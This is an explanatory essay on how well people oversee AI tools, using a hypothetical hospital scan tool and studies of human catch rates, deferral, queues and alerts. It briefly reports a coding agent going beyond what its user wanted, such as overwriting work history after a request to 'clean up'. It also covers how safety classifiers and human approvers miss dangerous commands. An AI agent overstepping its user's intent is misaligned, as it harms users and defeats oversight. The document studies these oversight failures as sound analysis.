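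A tool can also get worse while people are using it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with heart sound recordings. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that, according to the instructions, had been 96 percent accurate in validation. The AI was actually right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

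The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. As a precaution, half of them also classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. This did not protect them, but it gave the researchers a measure of unaided performance, which stayed roughly level throughout. From the second block on, people with the AI did worse than people without it.

In the last block the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, so the participants' accuracy equalled the share of errors they caught. They scored 58 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They corrected many individual answers without realising that the system had failed. Only 12.5 percent mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5 percent did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. A hospital that relies on its radiologists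 to report a failing tool could wait a long time, so it should also track the tool's overall results.

The researchers compressed the failure into 40 recordings and always presented the blocks in the same order. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much of the final drop came from the AI's answers and how much from the mismatch. A real failure might be slower and harder to notice, but a real doctor would have more information than the participants, who had no patient to examine and no other test results.

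Errors were much rarer in a large test of people supervising a coding agent. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask users to approve commands one by one, but Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automatic classifier that blocks dangerous commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why and presents, among other evidence, a study of 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task, during which the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

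The testers got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The long run of harmless requests may have raised their threshold for refusing, but tiredness or boredom would produce the same decline, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

The overlap between the testers' errors and the classifier's is more useful to a designer than either headline figure. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or 5 percent. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. A designer who has a person check what this classifier lets through should therefore plan on a catch rate nearer 5 percent than 13.6 percent. The hospital should expect something similar, because a bleed too faint for the tool to detect is often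 hard for a person to see.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the product and wanted to justify the change. The testers were also working in a test environment instead of on their own code, and had little to lose by clicking "approve". The company does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the study, so the comparison leaves out false overrides. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is very large, and Anthropic's commercial interest can hardly explain why 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

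### How often people spoil a correct output

Researchers report false overrides less often than catches, but their rate can sometimes be calculated from the formula. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was wrong on 10 percent of recordings and the participants on about 18.5 percent. The participants must therefore have misclassified between about 9 percent of the recordings the AI got right, if they corrected none of its errors, and about 21 percent, if they corrected all of them. Both figures are several times the 2 percent in the hospital example. The mammography readers also gave a wrong rating about one time in five when the suggestion was correct, although some of those ratings may have been only one step off on a multi-category scale.

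These figures seem to contradict the idea that people defer to machines, but *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile the two. It reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and found that people mostly stuck to their own view whether or not the AI was right. When the AI's advice conflicted with a person's first answer, people adopted correct advice only 34 percent of the time and rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time.

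An 80 percent rejection rate covers only cases in which the person had already reached the right answer, so it isn't the share of all AI errors that people catch. If the person and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, and nothing prompts the person to check again. Berger and colleagues concluded from their signal detection model that people have trouble telling good advice from bad and also take too little of it. This low sensitivity can produce over-reliance in one study and under-reliance in another, depending on where people set their threshold for accepting advice.

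Under-reliance does the most harm when the machine is very good. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 participants on a detection task with and without an aid, and compared their results with the best possible use of the aid. The participants always fell short, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance enough to match the quality of the aid.

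In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which cites 2025 work by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues on highly reliable aids, suggests some reasons. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it. They underestimate the system's accuracy, even after seeing its statistics, and they tend to trust human judgment more than a machine's. These explanations are plausible, but even without them, overseers could make a very accurate tool worse because it makes so few errors for them to correct. An overseer who is 32 times as likely to override a wrong reading as a correct one just breaks even with a 97 percent accurate tool, and makes a 99.7 percent accurate tool worse.

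A more reliable machine can also lower the catch rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed résumés less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, and did worse. If the hospital's developers improve the tool, the department's results might barely change.

### When the pair does better than either alone

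The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments to show how often adding a person helps. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

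The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Both comparisons are correct, but a vendor can quote only the first. The second matters more for oversight, because the hospital already has the tool and wants to know what the radiologist adds to it.

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and an AI with 73 percent accuracy on both. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people managed 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still less than the AI by itself. The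 researchers propose that this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

Most of these experiments asked people to choose among fixed options, as a radiologist does when deciding between "bleed" and "no bleed", and such tasks showed losses on average. But the results varied widely, and many participants were crowdworkers or students doing tasks built for the experiments. An average across tasks involving bird pictures, house prices and X-rays can't predict the result in one radiology department.

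Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of their agents' work by hand, so extraction errors may remain. Such errors are unlikely, though, to have reproduced the 2024 result by chance.

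In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access and 74 percent for those without, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that such experiments give people a poor chance to do well. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials. When the AI explained its answers and people also got feedback, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. The first estimate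 is uncertain and compatible with no benefit, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may account for the gap. These results are a good reason to tell the radiologist what surgery or a later scan revealed, which few departments do routinely for every case, but they are not yet evidence that doing so would raise her catch rate by any particular amount.

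People sometimes add a great deal to the AI's performance. In the heart-sound study, they were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks, including one where the AI got every case wrong. A Swedish trial, also in Sánchez's review, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent, without increasing false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment can provide that AI helps radiologists. But no group had its scans read by the AI alone, so we can't tell from the trial how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

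In the successful cases, the person is often better at the task than the machine, at least where the machine fails. That was true of the birds, and it became true of the heart sounds as the AI deteriorated, although even then the participants would have done better without it. The person can also check the output easily. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in breast screening because it marks a spot that the reader can look at, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it fits Anthropic's figures from ordinary use. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of its requests to run a command. This may be because a plan is easy to compare with what the user wanted, but plans may also be wrong more often than commands.

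People are also more likely to catch a machine's errors when they have information it lacks. A radiologist may know that the patient fell down the stairs that morning and takes blood thinners, or she may have last year's scan for comparison. If she has only the image the tool used and a few minutes to read it, she is more likely to repeat the tool's mistakes.

Having a person judge each case separately from the AI is a less certain remedy. Berger and colleagues used people's recorded decisions to simulate a scheme in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. The scheme was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. But the gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person was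 right, the tie-breaker sided against the AI only 47 percent of the time, whereas 80 percent of people given wrong advice rejected it. A hospital mainly concerned about bleeds the tool misses could therefore catch fewer of them under this scheme, even as overall accuracy rose.

### What the hospital can plan on

None of these studies measured radiologists reading head scans, so the hospital can't take its catch rate from them. But it can use them to see how low its false-override rate would have to be. The table applies measured catch rates to the hypothetical tool, which makes 30 errors in 1,000 scans.

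| If she caught errors as often as | Catch rate | Errors removed per day | She does net harm if false overrides exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers late in a session | 5% | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| Claude Code testers overall | 13.6% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Inexperienced mammography readers | 20% | 6 | 0.6% |
| Very experienced mammography readers | 45% | 14 | 1.4% |
| Heart-sound participants, last block | 58% | 17 | 1.8% |

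Even in the most favourable row, she must leave more than 98 percent of the tool's correct readings alone. The heart-sound participants left at most 91 percent alone when the AI was working well. Radiologists reading scans in their own specialty may be far more selective, but the hospital would have to show this by testing its own staff on scans with known answers, with errors about as rare as they are in practice. Until it does, it has little evidence for claiming that she will catch "most" errors.

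Having radiologists review the 850 scans that the tool keeps would achieve little, even on generous assumptions. With a sensitivity of 2.05 and the best possible threshold, the radiologist would catch about one error in eight and make almost no false overrides, so the 9 wrong readings would fall to between 8 and 9. At five minutes a scan, she and her colleagues would spend 71 hours a day for a net reduction of less than one error. The review would be more worthwhile if missed bleeds were given more weight, or if there were a way to pick out the few dozen of these scans on which the tool is most likely to have missed one.

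## Choosing which cases a person sees first

Picking out those few dozen scans is a budgeting problem. The radiologist has a fixed number of minutes, and a minute she spends on one scan isn't available for another. Reviewing a scan averts harm only if the tool has misread it and she puts it right. The value of a minute of review is therefore

(chance the machine is wrong × chance the person fixes it × loss if the error stands) ÷ minutes the review takes.

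The hospital should start with the scans that have the highest value per minute and work down until time runs out. Any other order would spend time on some scans that would be more valuable spent on others.

Suppose the hospital has 300 minutes of review time a day. As before, the tool makes 30 errors on 1,000 scans, 5 of them missed bleeds and 25 false marks. But one of the missed bleeds is now in a patient who takes blood thinners and could die of it. A false mark counts as 1 unit of loss, a missed bleed in a patient on blood thinners as 50, and any other missed bleed as 10. These figures are invented.

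| Group | Scans | Errors | Share she fixes | Average loss per error | Minutes per scan | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blurred scans | 100 | 20 | 60% | 1 | 3 | 0.04 |
| B: patients on blood thinners | 50 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| C: all other scans | 850 | 9 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.005 |

A common approach is to review first the cases on which the machine is least certain. Here those are the blurred scans in group A, where the tool is wrong on one scan in five. Reviewing all 100 takes her full 300 minutes and averts 20 × 0.6 × 1 = 12 units of loss. If she instead ranks cases by value per minute, she starts with group B, which takes 250 minutes and averts 25 units on average. In the remaining 50 minutes she can review about 17 blurred scans and avert 2 more units, for a total of 27.

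This way she prevents more than twice as much loss, but she corrects only 2 or 3 errors a day instead of 12. If the hospital judged her by the number of errors she corrected, it would push her to go back to the blurred scans.

The rule leaves out false overrides, in which she changes a correct reading to a wrong one. To include them, the hospital subtracts the loss it expects them to cause. At a false-override rate of 2 percent and a loss of 1 unit each, the total falls from 27 to about 26 and the order stays the same. In group C, false overrides would offset most of the 22 units of loss that a full review could avert.

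The chance of fixing an error in time also falls as patients wait, so software that orders the list has to keep recalculating it.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a closely related result for teams of people and AI models that can each take a fixed share of the tasks. The best policy gives each task to the agent with the highest expected accuracy on it after subtracting a "shadow price" that reflects how scarce that agent's capacity is. With one person and one machine, the person gets the cases where her advantage over the machine is largest, which may not be the cases where the machine is least sure. In tests on several datasets, one of which used a real person's labels for noisy photographs, such policies beat random assignment with the same workloads. The experiments count all errors equally, and the capacity limit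 is a share of tasks, so the hospital's rule adds the loss and the minutes to the paper's result.

The shadow price is useful in arguments about staffing. The radiologist spends the last minutes of her day on group A, so an extra hour would avert 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 units. Once she has the 550 minutes needed for all of groups A and B, another hour would avert only about 0.3 units.

### Who sets the loss values

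The order in the example depends on counting a missed bleed in a patient on blood thinners as 50 false marks. Group B comes first only if that figure is above 20. If the hospital set it at 10, the same as for any other missed bleed, the radiologist would spend all 300 minutes on blurred scans. The people who set the values therefore only have to agree on whether the figure is above or below 20, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact number.

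Software that ranks cases or raises alarms contains loss values even if nobody has written them down. Ranking by uncertainty treats all errors as equally harmful, and a vendor's default alarm threshold implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Research on referral mostly takes the values as given. Wu and colleagues leave unequal losses to future work, and other studies assume that the decision-maker knows the losses.

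The developers know the tool's error rates but have no special knowledge of what a missed bleed does to a patient. Clinicians know that, managers know what unnecessary transfers cost, and patients bear most of the harm. It seems sensible for a clinical committee that includes patients to set the values, and for the developers to show the committee at which values the order of review would change. The committee should also record its reasons, because if somebody later lowers a value to shorten the queue, it will look like any other software setting.

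### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have a method called learning to defer, which learns from data which cases to refer to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version.

1. Developers collect cases for which they have both the correct answer and an expert's answer.
2. They build a model with one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "refer".
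3. In training, they push up the score of the correct answer on every case, and push up the score of "refer" on the cases that the expert got right.
4. In use, the model refers a case if "refer" scores at least as high as its best answer.

With enough data, a model that learns to defer refers a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's own best answer. This differs from abstention, which depends only on the model's uncertainty. Suppose the tool has a 55 percent chance of reading a badly blurred scan correctly and the radiologist has a 50 percent chance. A tool that abstains when it is unsure would refer the scan, but one that has learned to defer would read it itself. Repeating the scan might be better than either.

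The standard version treats all errors as equally harmful and gives no weight to the expert's time, so a hospital would have to specify how harmful each type of error is and how much each minute of the expert's time matters. It also assumes that the expert is equally accurate at all times. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning.

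Their own system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session, tracks whether her recent answers were right, and refers fewer cases to her when she is doing badly. It outperformed the standard method on image labelling, chest X-rays and hate speech. Most of this evidence comes from simulated experts. For the chest X-rays, the researchers took the shape of the decline in accuracy from a study of fatigue in trainee radiologists and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The only real answers came from three people who had labelled small pictures of animals and vehicles. When the researchers replayed these answers, the system gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest gain could be due to chance.

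Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated all their experts. Each one improves briefly while warming up and then gets worse with every referred case, along a curve the researchers chose. Their system accounted for accumulated workload and did better than methods that ignored it. This shows that tracking workload helps if people tire in roughly this way, but it provides little evidence about whether radiologists do. The simulated experts also made mistakes at random, whereas real experts make more mistakes on hard cases, which are the ones a tool refers.

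A tool that decides more cases itself when it classifies the radiologist as tired also reduces human oversight, and it may get those cases wrong. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say experts should be able to override the system. The hospital could deal with tiredness more simply by limiting referrals per shift and scheduling breaks.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested people and found that the choice of cases can affect how well they perform. The paper first shows that referral methods send people a lopsided mix. In one chest X-ray dataset, about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three standard methods, set to refer 10 percent of all cases, referred between 38 and 48 percent of the cases with a collapsed lung.

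They then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants were less accurate on whichever type was more common. They classified 62 percent of the smooth galaxies correctly when nine in ten pictures were smooth, 72 percent when half were, and 79 percent when one in ten was. Participants may have expected a rough balance and started to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, though the researchers call this explanation exploratory. Research on visual search, such as airport baggage screening, has found the opposite pattern, in which people miss rare targets.

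The participants had no specialist training, got no feedback and didn't know what mix to expect, so radiologists may behave differently. Still, the result is another reason to measure the radiologist's error rate on the scans the tool refers, and to tell her roughly what mix to expect.

### Queues near capacity

A referral is useful only if somebody reads it in time. Suppose a radiologist can complete 10 reviews an hour and referrals arrive at random (more invented figures). In the simplest queueing model, which has one reviewer and reading times that vary randomly, the average time from a scan's arrival to the end of its review is

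1 hour ÷ (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour).

At 8 arrivals an hour, patients wait 30 minutes on average. At 9.5, they wait 2 hours, which is four times as long for 19 percent more arrivals. The share of scans that take more than an hour rises from about 14 percent to 61 percent. These are long-run figures, and a queue that starts the day empty takes many hours to reach the delays expected at 9.5. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the average wait never levels off.

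At 8 arrivals an hour, the radiologist is idle for about 12 minutes in every hour. This idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager may see it as spare capacity. If a hospital fills her time completely, delays will be long even if it forecasts the average number of referrals exactly.

One response is to refer fewer cases as the queue grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best policy for a language model that can either answer a question or send it to a queue of experts. Under this policy, the model refers a question when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the delay that one more question imposes on everything behind it. With the costs in their experiments, the model would never refer an answer with more than about a 69 percent chance of being right, and this threshold would fall as the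 queue filled. The experts in this study are also simulated and always right, and the costs are known in advance.

For the hospital, adjusting the threshold to the length of the queue is better than letting the list grow, unnoticed, beyond what radiologists can read. But a scan that the tool would refer at 9 a.m. may then go unread by a radiologist at 5 p.m. The emergency doctors need to know when this is happening, because "no bleeding" from the tool alone is weaker evidence than the same finding from both the tool and a radiologist.

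Another response is to reorder the queue. Many hospitals still read scans in order of arrival, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, a 2020 simulation study. Triage software moves suspicious scans to the front. In one deployment described in a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

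Such large savings are possible only where scans were waiting a long time. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared report times for patients with blood clots in the lungs before and after a Chicago hospital introduced a triage tool. During working hours, the average fell from 69 minutes to 47. At nights and weekends, when scans arrived less often, it fell by only 3 minutes, which could be chance. The researchers' queueing model predicted both results fairly well. However, they had to discard about a third of the scans because the recorded times were impossible, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital. A 2021 study of brain bleeds, *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, found shorter delays for inpatients and outpatients but no significant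 change for emergency patients, whose scans were probably already near the front of the queue.

Reordering the queue doesn't give the radiologist more time, so moving some scans forward makes others wait longer. In the queue with 9.5 arrivals an hour, scans wait 114 minutes on average before she opens them if none are flagged. If the tool flags one scan in ten, the flagged scans wait about 6 minutes on average and the rest wait 126. The extra 12 minutes hardly matter for most patients, but those who wait longer now include any patient whose bleed the tool missed.

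Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, studied this effect with several tools in use at once in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025). The FDA has cleared more than 87 triage tools, most of which look for a single condition. In the researchers' model of brain imaging, patients with a condition that a tool looks for wait less, while patients with other urgent conditions can wait substantially longer. Ranking the flagged conditions by urgency helps patients with the most urgent ones and delays patients with those ranked lower. The order in which patients are seen can therefore depend on which conditions vendors have built tools for. A hospital can estimate these delays before buying a tool by using the type of queueing model in *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*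 (2023), which needs figures for arrivals, reading times, prevalence and the tool's accuracy.

### Why most alerts can be false

When a tool selects cases, enough of its alerts also have to be correct that people keep taking them seriously. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a condition, and a tool flags 90 percent of those who have it and clears 90 percent of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are well. Only 9 of the 108 alerts, or about 8 percent, are correct.

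Catching the tenth sick patient would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 9 percent. Correctly clearing 99 percent of healthy patients instead of 90 percent would raise it to about 48 percent. When a condition is rare, this share depends mostly on how often the tool wrongly flags healthy people.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on which patients the tool is used on. The lung-clot tool in Chicago had a reported accuracy of close to 90 percent on both measures. Doctors had ordered those scans because they already suspected a clot, and 15 percent of the patients had one. At that prevalence, about 60 percent of the alerts would be real. If the hospital ran the same tool on every chest scan, most of the alerts would probably be false.

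Process plants have had to decide for decades which events to bring to an operator's attention. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. Current alarm-management standards, such as ISA-18.2 in the United States and its international counterpart IEC 62682, reserve the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, engineers write down the likely cause, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. An event that requires no action from the operator may be logged but doesn't sound an alarm. As a rough guide, ISA-18.2 treats one alarm every ten minutes as a manageable load for one operator, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood.

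These questions largely match the value-per-minute rule, since they cover the loss, whether the person can prevent it and how much time she has. A hospital could require the same entry for each type of flag before letting a vendor turn it on.

Medicine has often added alerts without such a test. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts in computerised prescribing systems. Many of the overrides were correct, because the warning was trivial or the doctor already knew about the risk. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed nine alerts has little reason to read the tenth closely. Telling doctors to concentrate won't fix this problem, known as alert fatigue, while they are right to dismiss most of the alerts.

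### Tiered approval in coding agents

Coding agents' requests for permission raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of the agent's requests to run commands or change files, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from paid testers, who refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

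Users also took steps to stop the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Asking for approval too often may therefore lead users to bypass it entirely.

Anthropic's remedy was to sort actions into tiers by the harm they could do. The agent can read and search files without asking, since this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review and undo the changes. Everything else, including most shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project, goes to the automatic classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

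The classifier has two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower check re-examines only the actions the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would flag about 9 of them along with 850 harmless actions, so about 1 percent of its alerts would be real. The two stages together would flag 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 17 percent of the alerts would be real.

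The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

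The hospital could sort the tool's readings in a similar way. A false mark on a patient who is about to see a neurosurgeon is fairly easy to correct, because the surgeon will look at the scan before operating. A false "no bleeding" result that sends someone home is much harder to correct. The tool might release the first kind of reading by itself, while a second program checks the other kind and refers doubtful cases to the radiologist. This scheme depends on the surgeon actually checking the scan, and a surgeon who assumes that a radiologist has already confirmed the mark may not catch the error.

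### Errors in the cases nobody flags

Any rule for choosing which cases to review also determines which cases nobody will look at. In the 300-minute example, the unreviewed cases are the 850 scans in group C, which include 9 errors, and most of the blurred scans. An unflagged scan may be one the tool read correctly, one it misread with confidence, or one with a problem the tool isn't designed to detect. Staff may still assume that an unflagged scan is safe, much as the breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that their AI had not marked.

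A rule that refers cases to a person when the tool's own confidence is low can't catch the errors the tool makes with high confidence. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer medical exam questions 20 times each. When all 20 answers to a question agreed, the models were right only 79 percent and 68 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but agreement shows only that a model is consistent, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer. In the study's simulations, a policy that trusted the agreement score as given did far worse on these questions than one that learned from the experts' answers how reliable the score was.

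A tool may also fail to mention a problem because nobody asked about it. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short descriptions of scans that each contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models reported the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 percent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding in its usable answers, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83 percent of cases.

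These were constructed descriptions rather than real scans, and other language models judged the answers. But people do something similar. In an experiment Shin cites, 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. The hospital must ensure that "no bleeding" does not reach the ward as "normal scan", because a tool built to find blood may not report a tumour or a fractured skull.

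Shin added a second model and gave it the same description, with an open question about what the report had left out. In 24 cases it recovered every omitted finding. On 24 matched cases with nothing dangerous to find, it raised 3 false alerts, or about 12 percent. At that rate, checking the hospital's 850 unflagged scans would produce about 100 false alerts a day, which would take more than eight hours to review at five minutes each. The hospital would have to rank those alerts against its other cases, and many would probably rank too low to be reviewed within the 300 minutes.

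Random review is a less demanding safeguard. Every day, the radiologist reads a few randomly chosen unflagged scans without seeing the tool's answer. Reading ten would take the 50 minutes that she would otherwise spend on blurred scans, which would reduce the averted loss by about 2 units. She would rarely find an error on a single day, but over a month she would read 300 scans, which should contain about 3 errors if the tool is performing as expected. If they contained 15, the hospital would have good evidence that something had gone wrong.

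The hospital needs this information because the value-per-minute rule requires an error rate for group C, which only reviews of group C can supply. Saketos and colleagues show that if a system wrongly classifies a certain kind of answer as reliable, it stops referring those answers and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. They propose assuming the worst about each kind of answer until enough reviews have come back. A system that has stopped referring cases to a tired expert also has no way to detect when she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasional extra referrals.

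The hospital could weight the lottery toward scans where a missed bleed would do the most harm, as long as it records each scan's chance of selection. An error found in a group sampled at 1 in 20 then counts as about 20 errors, and one found in a group sampled at 1 in 100 counts as about 100. The radiologist will also miss some errors in her sample, so the hospital should treat its estimate as a minimum until it has compared the sampled readings with later scans and surgical findings, which would reveal some of the errors she missed.

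## Matching people's trust to the machine's reliability

After the hospital chooses which scans a radiologist checks, she still has to decide whether to accept the tool's reading of each one. Suppose two radiologists each check all 1,000 daily readings, 30 of which are wrong, and each accepts 97 percent overall (all the hospital's figures are invented). The first accepts right and wrong readings at the same 97 percent rate. She catches about 1 error and overrides about 29 correct readings, so about 58 readings are wrong at the end of the day. The second accepts 99 percent of the right readings and a third of the wrong ones. She catches 20 errors and overrides about 10 correct readings, so about 20 readings are wrong at the end of the day.

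The first chooses which readings to override no better than chance and nearly doubles the number of errors, while the second removes a third of them. Both have an acceptance rate of 97 percent, which matches the tool's accuracy, so a manager who looked only at those figures might conclude that both trust the tool to the right degree.

### Measuring reliance

To tell the two apart, the hospital needs to know how often a radiologist accepts the tool's reading when it is right (100 percent minus her false-override rate) and how often she accepts it when it is wrong (100 percent minus her catch rate). She under-relies on the tool if the first rate is low and over-relies on it if the second is high. Calculating either rate requires the correct answer for each scan, whereas software can log acceptances automatically, which may be why acceptance rates are so common.

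Even these two rates can mislead, because a radiologist who accepts a correct reading may have already reached the same answer herself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two measures that avoid this problem. Both require the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

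Suppose a radiologist reads 200 scans before seeing the tool's answers, and disagrees with it on 40. The tool is right on 25 of these and she is right on 15. She switches to the tool's answer on 10 of the 25, so her relative AI reliance is 40 percent. She keeps her own answer on 12 of the 15, so her relative self-reliance is 80 percent. She ends up right on 22 of the 40 scans, but would have been right on 25 if she had switched every time. Her main problem is therefore under-reliance, which a manager would miss by looking only at how well she resists wrong advice.

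Many studies use less informative measures, which don't show whether following the AI was a good idea. Eight of the 22 experiments measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure with the same limitation for numerical answers, called weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's number.

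People's stated trust can change separately from both kinds of reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. In that study, participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. A radiologist who says in a survey that she has become wary of the tool may therefore still be accepting its mistakes.

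Most studies of how to improve people's reliance on AI have tested participants with no special knowledge of the task. Lay people or crowdworkers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. A hospital can use the results to decide what to try, but not to predict how much its radiologists would improve.

### Showing confidence for each case

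A radiologist can use a confidence figure for each scan to decide where to look harder. In the earlier example, the tool would display 99 percent on the 900 clean scans and 79 percent on the 100 blurred ones.

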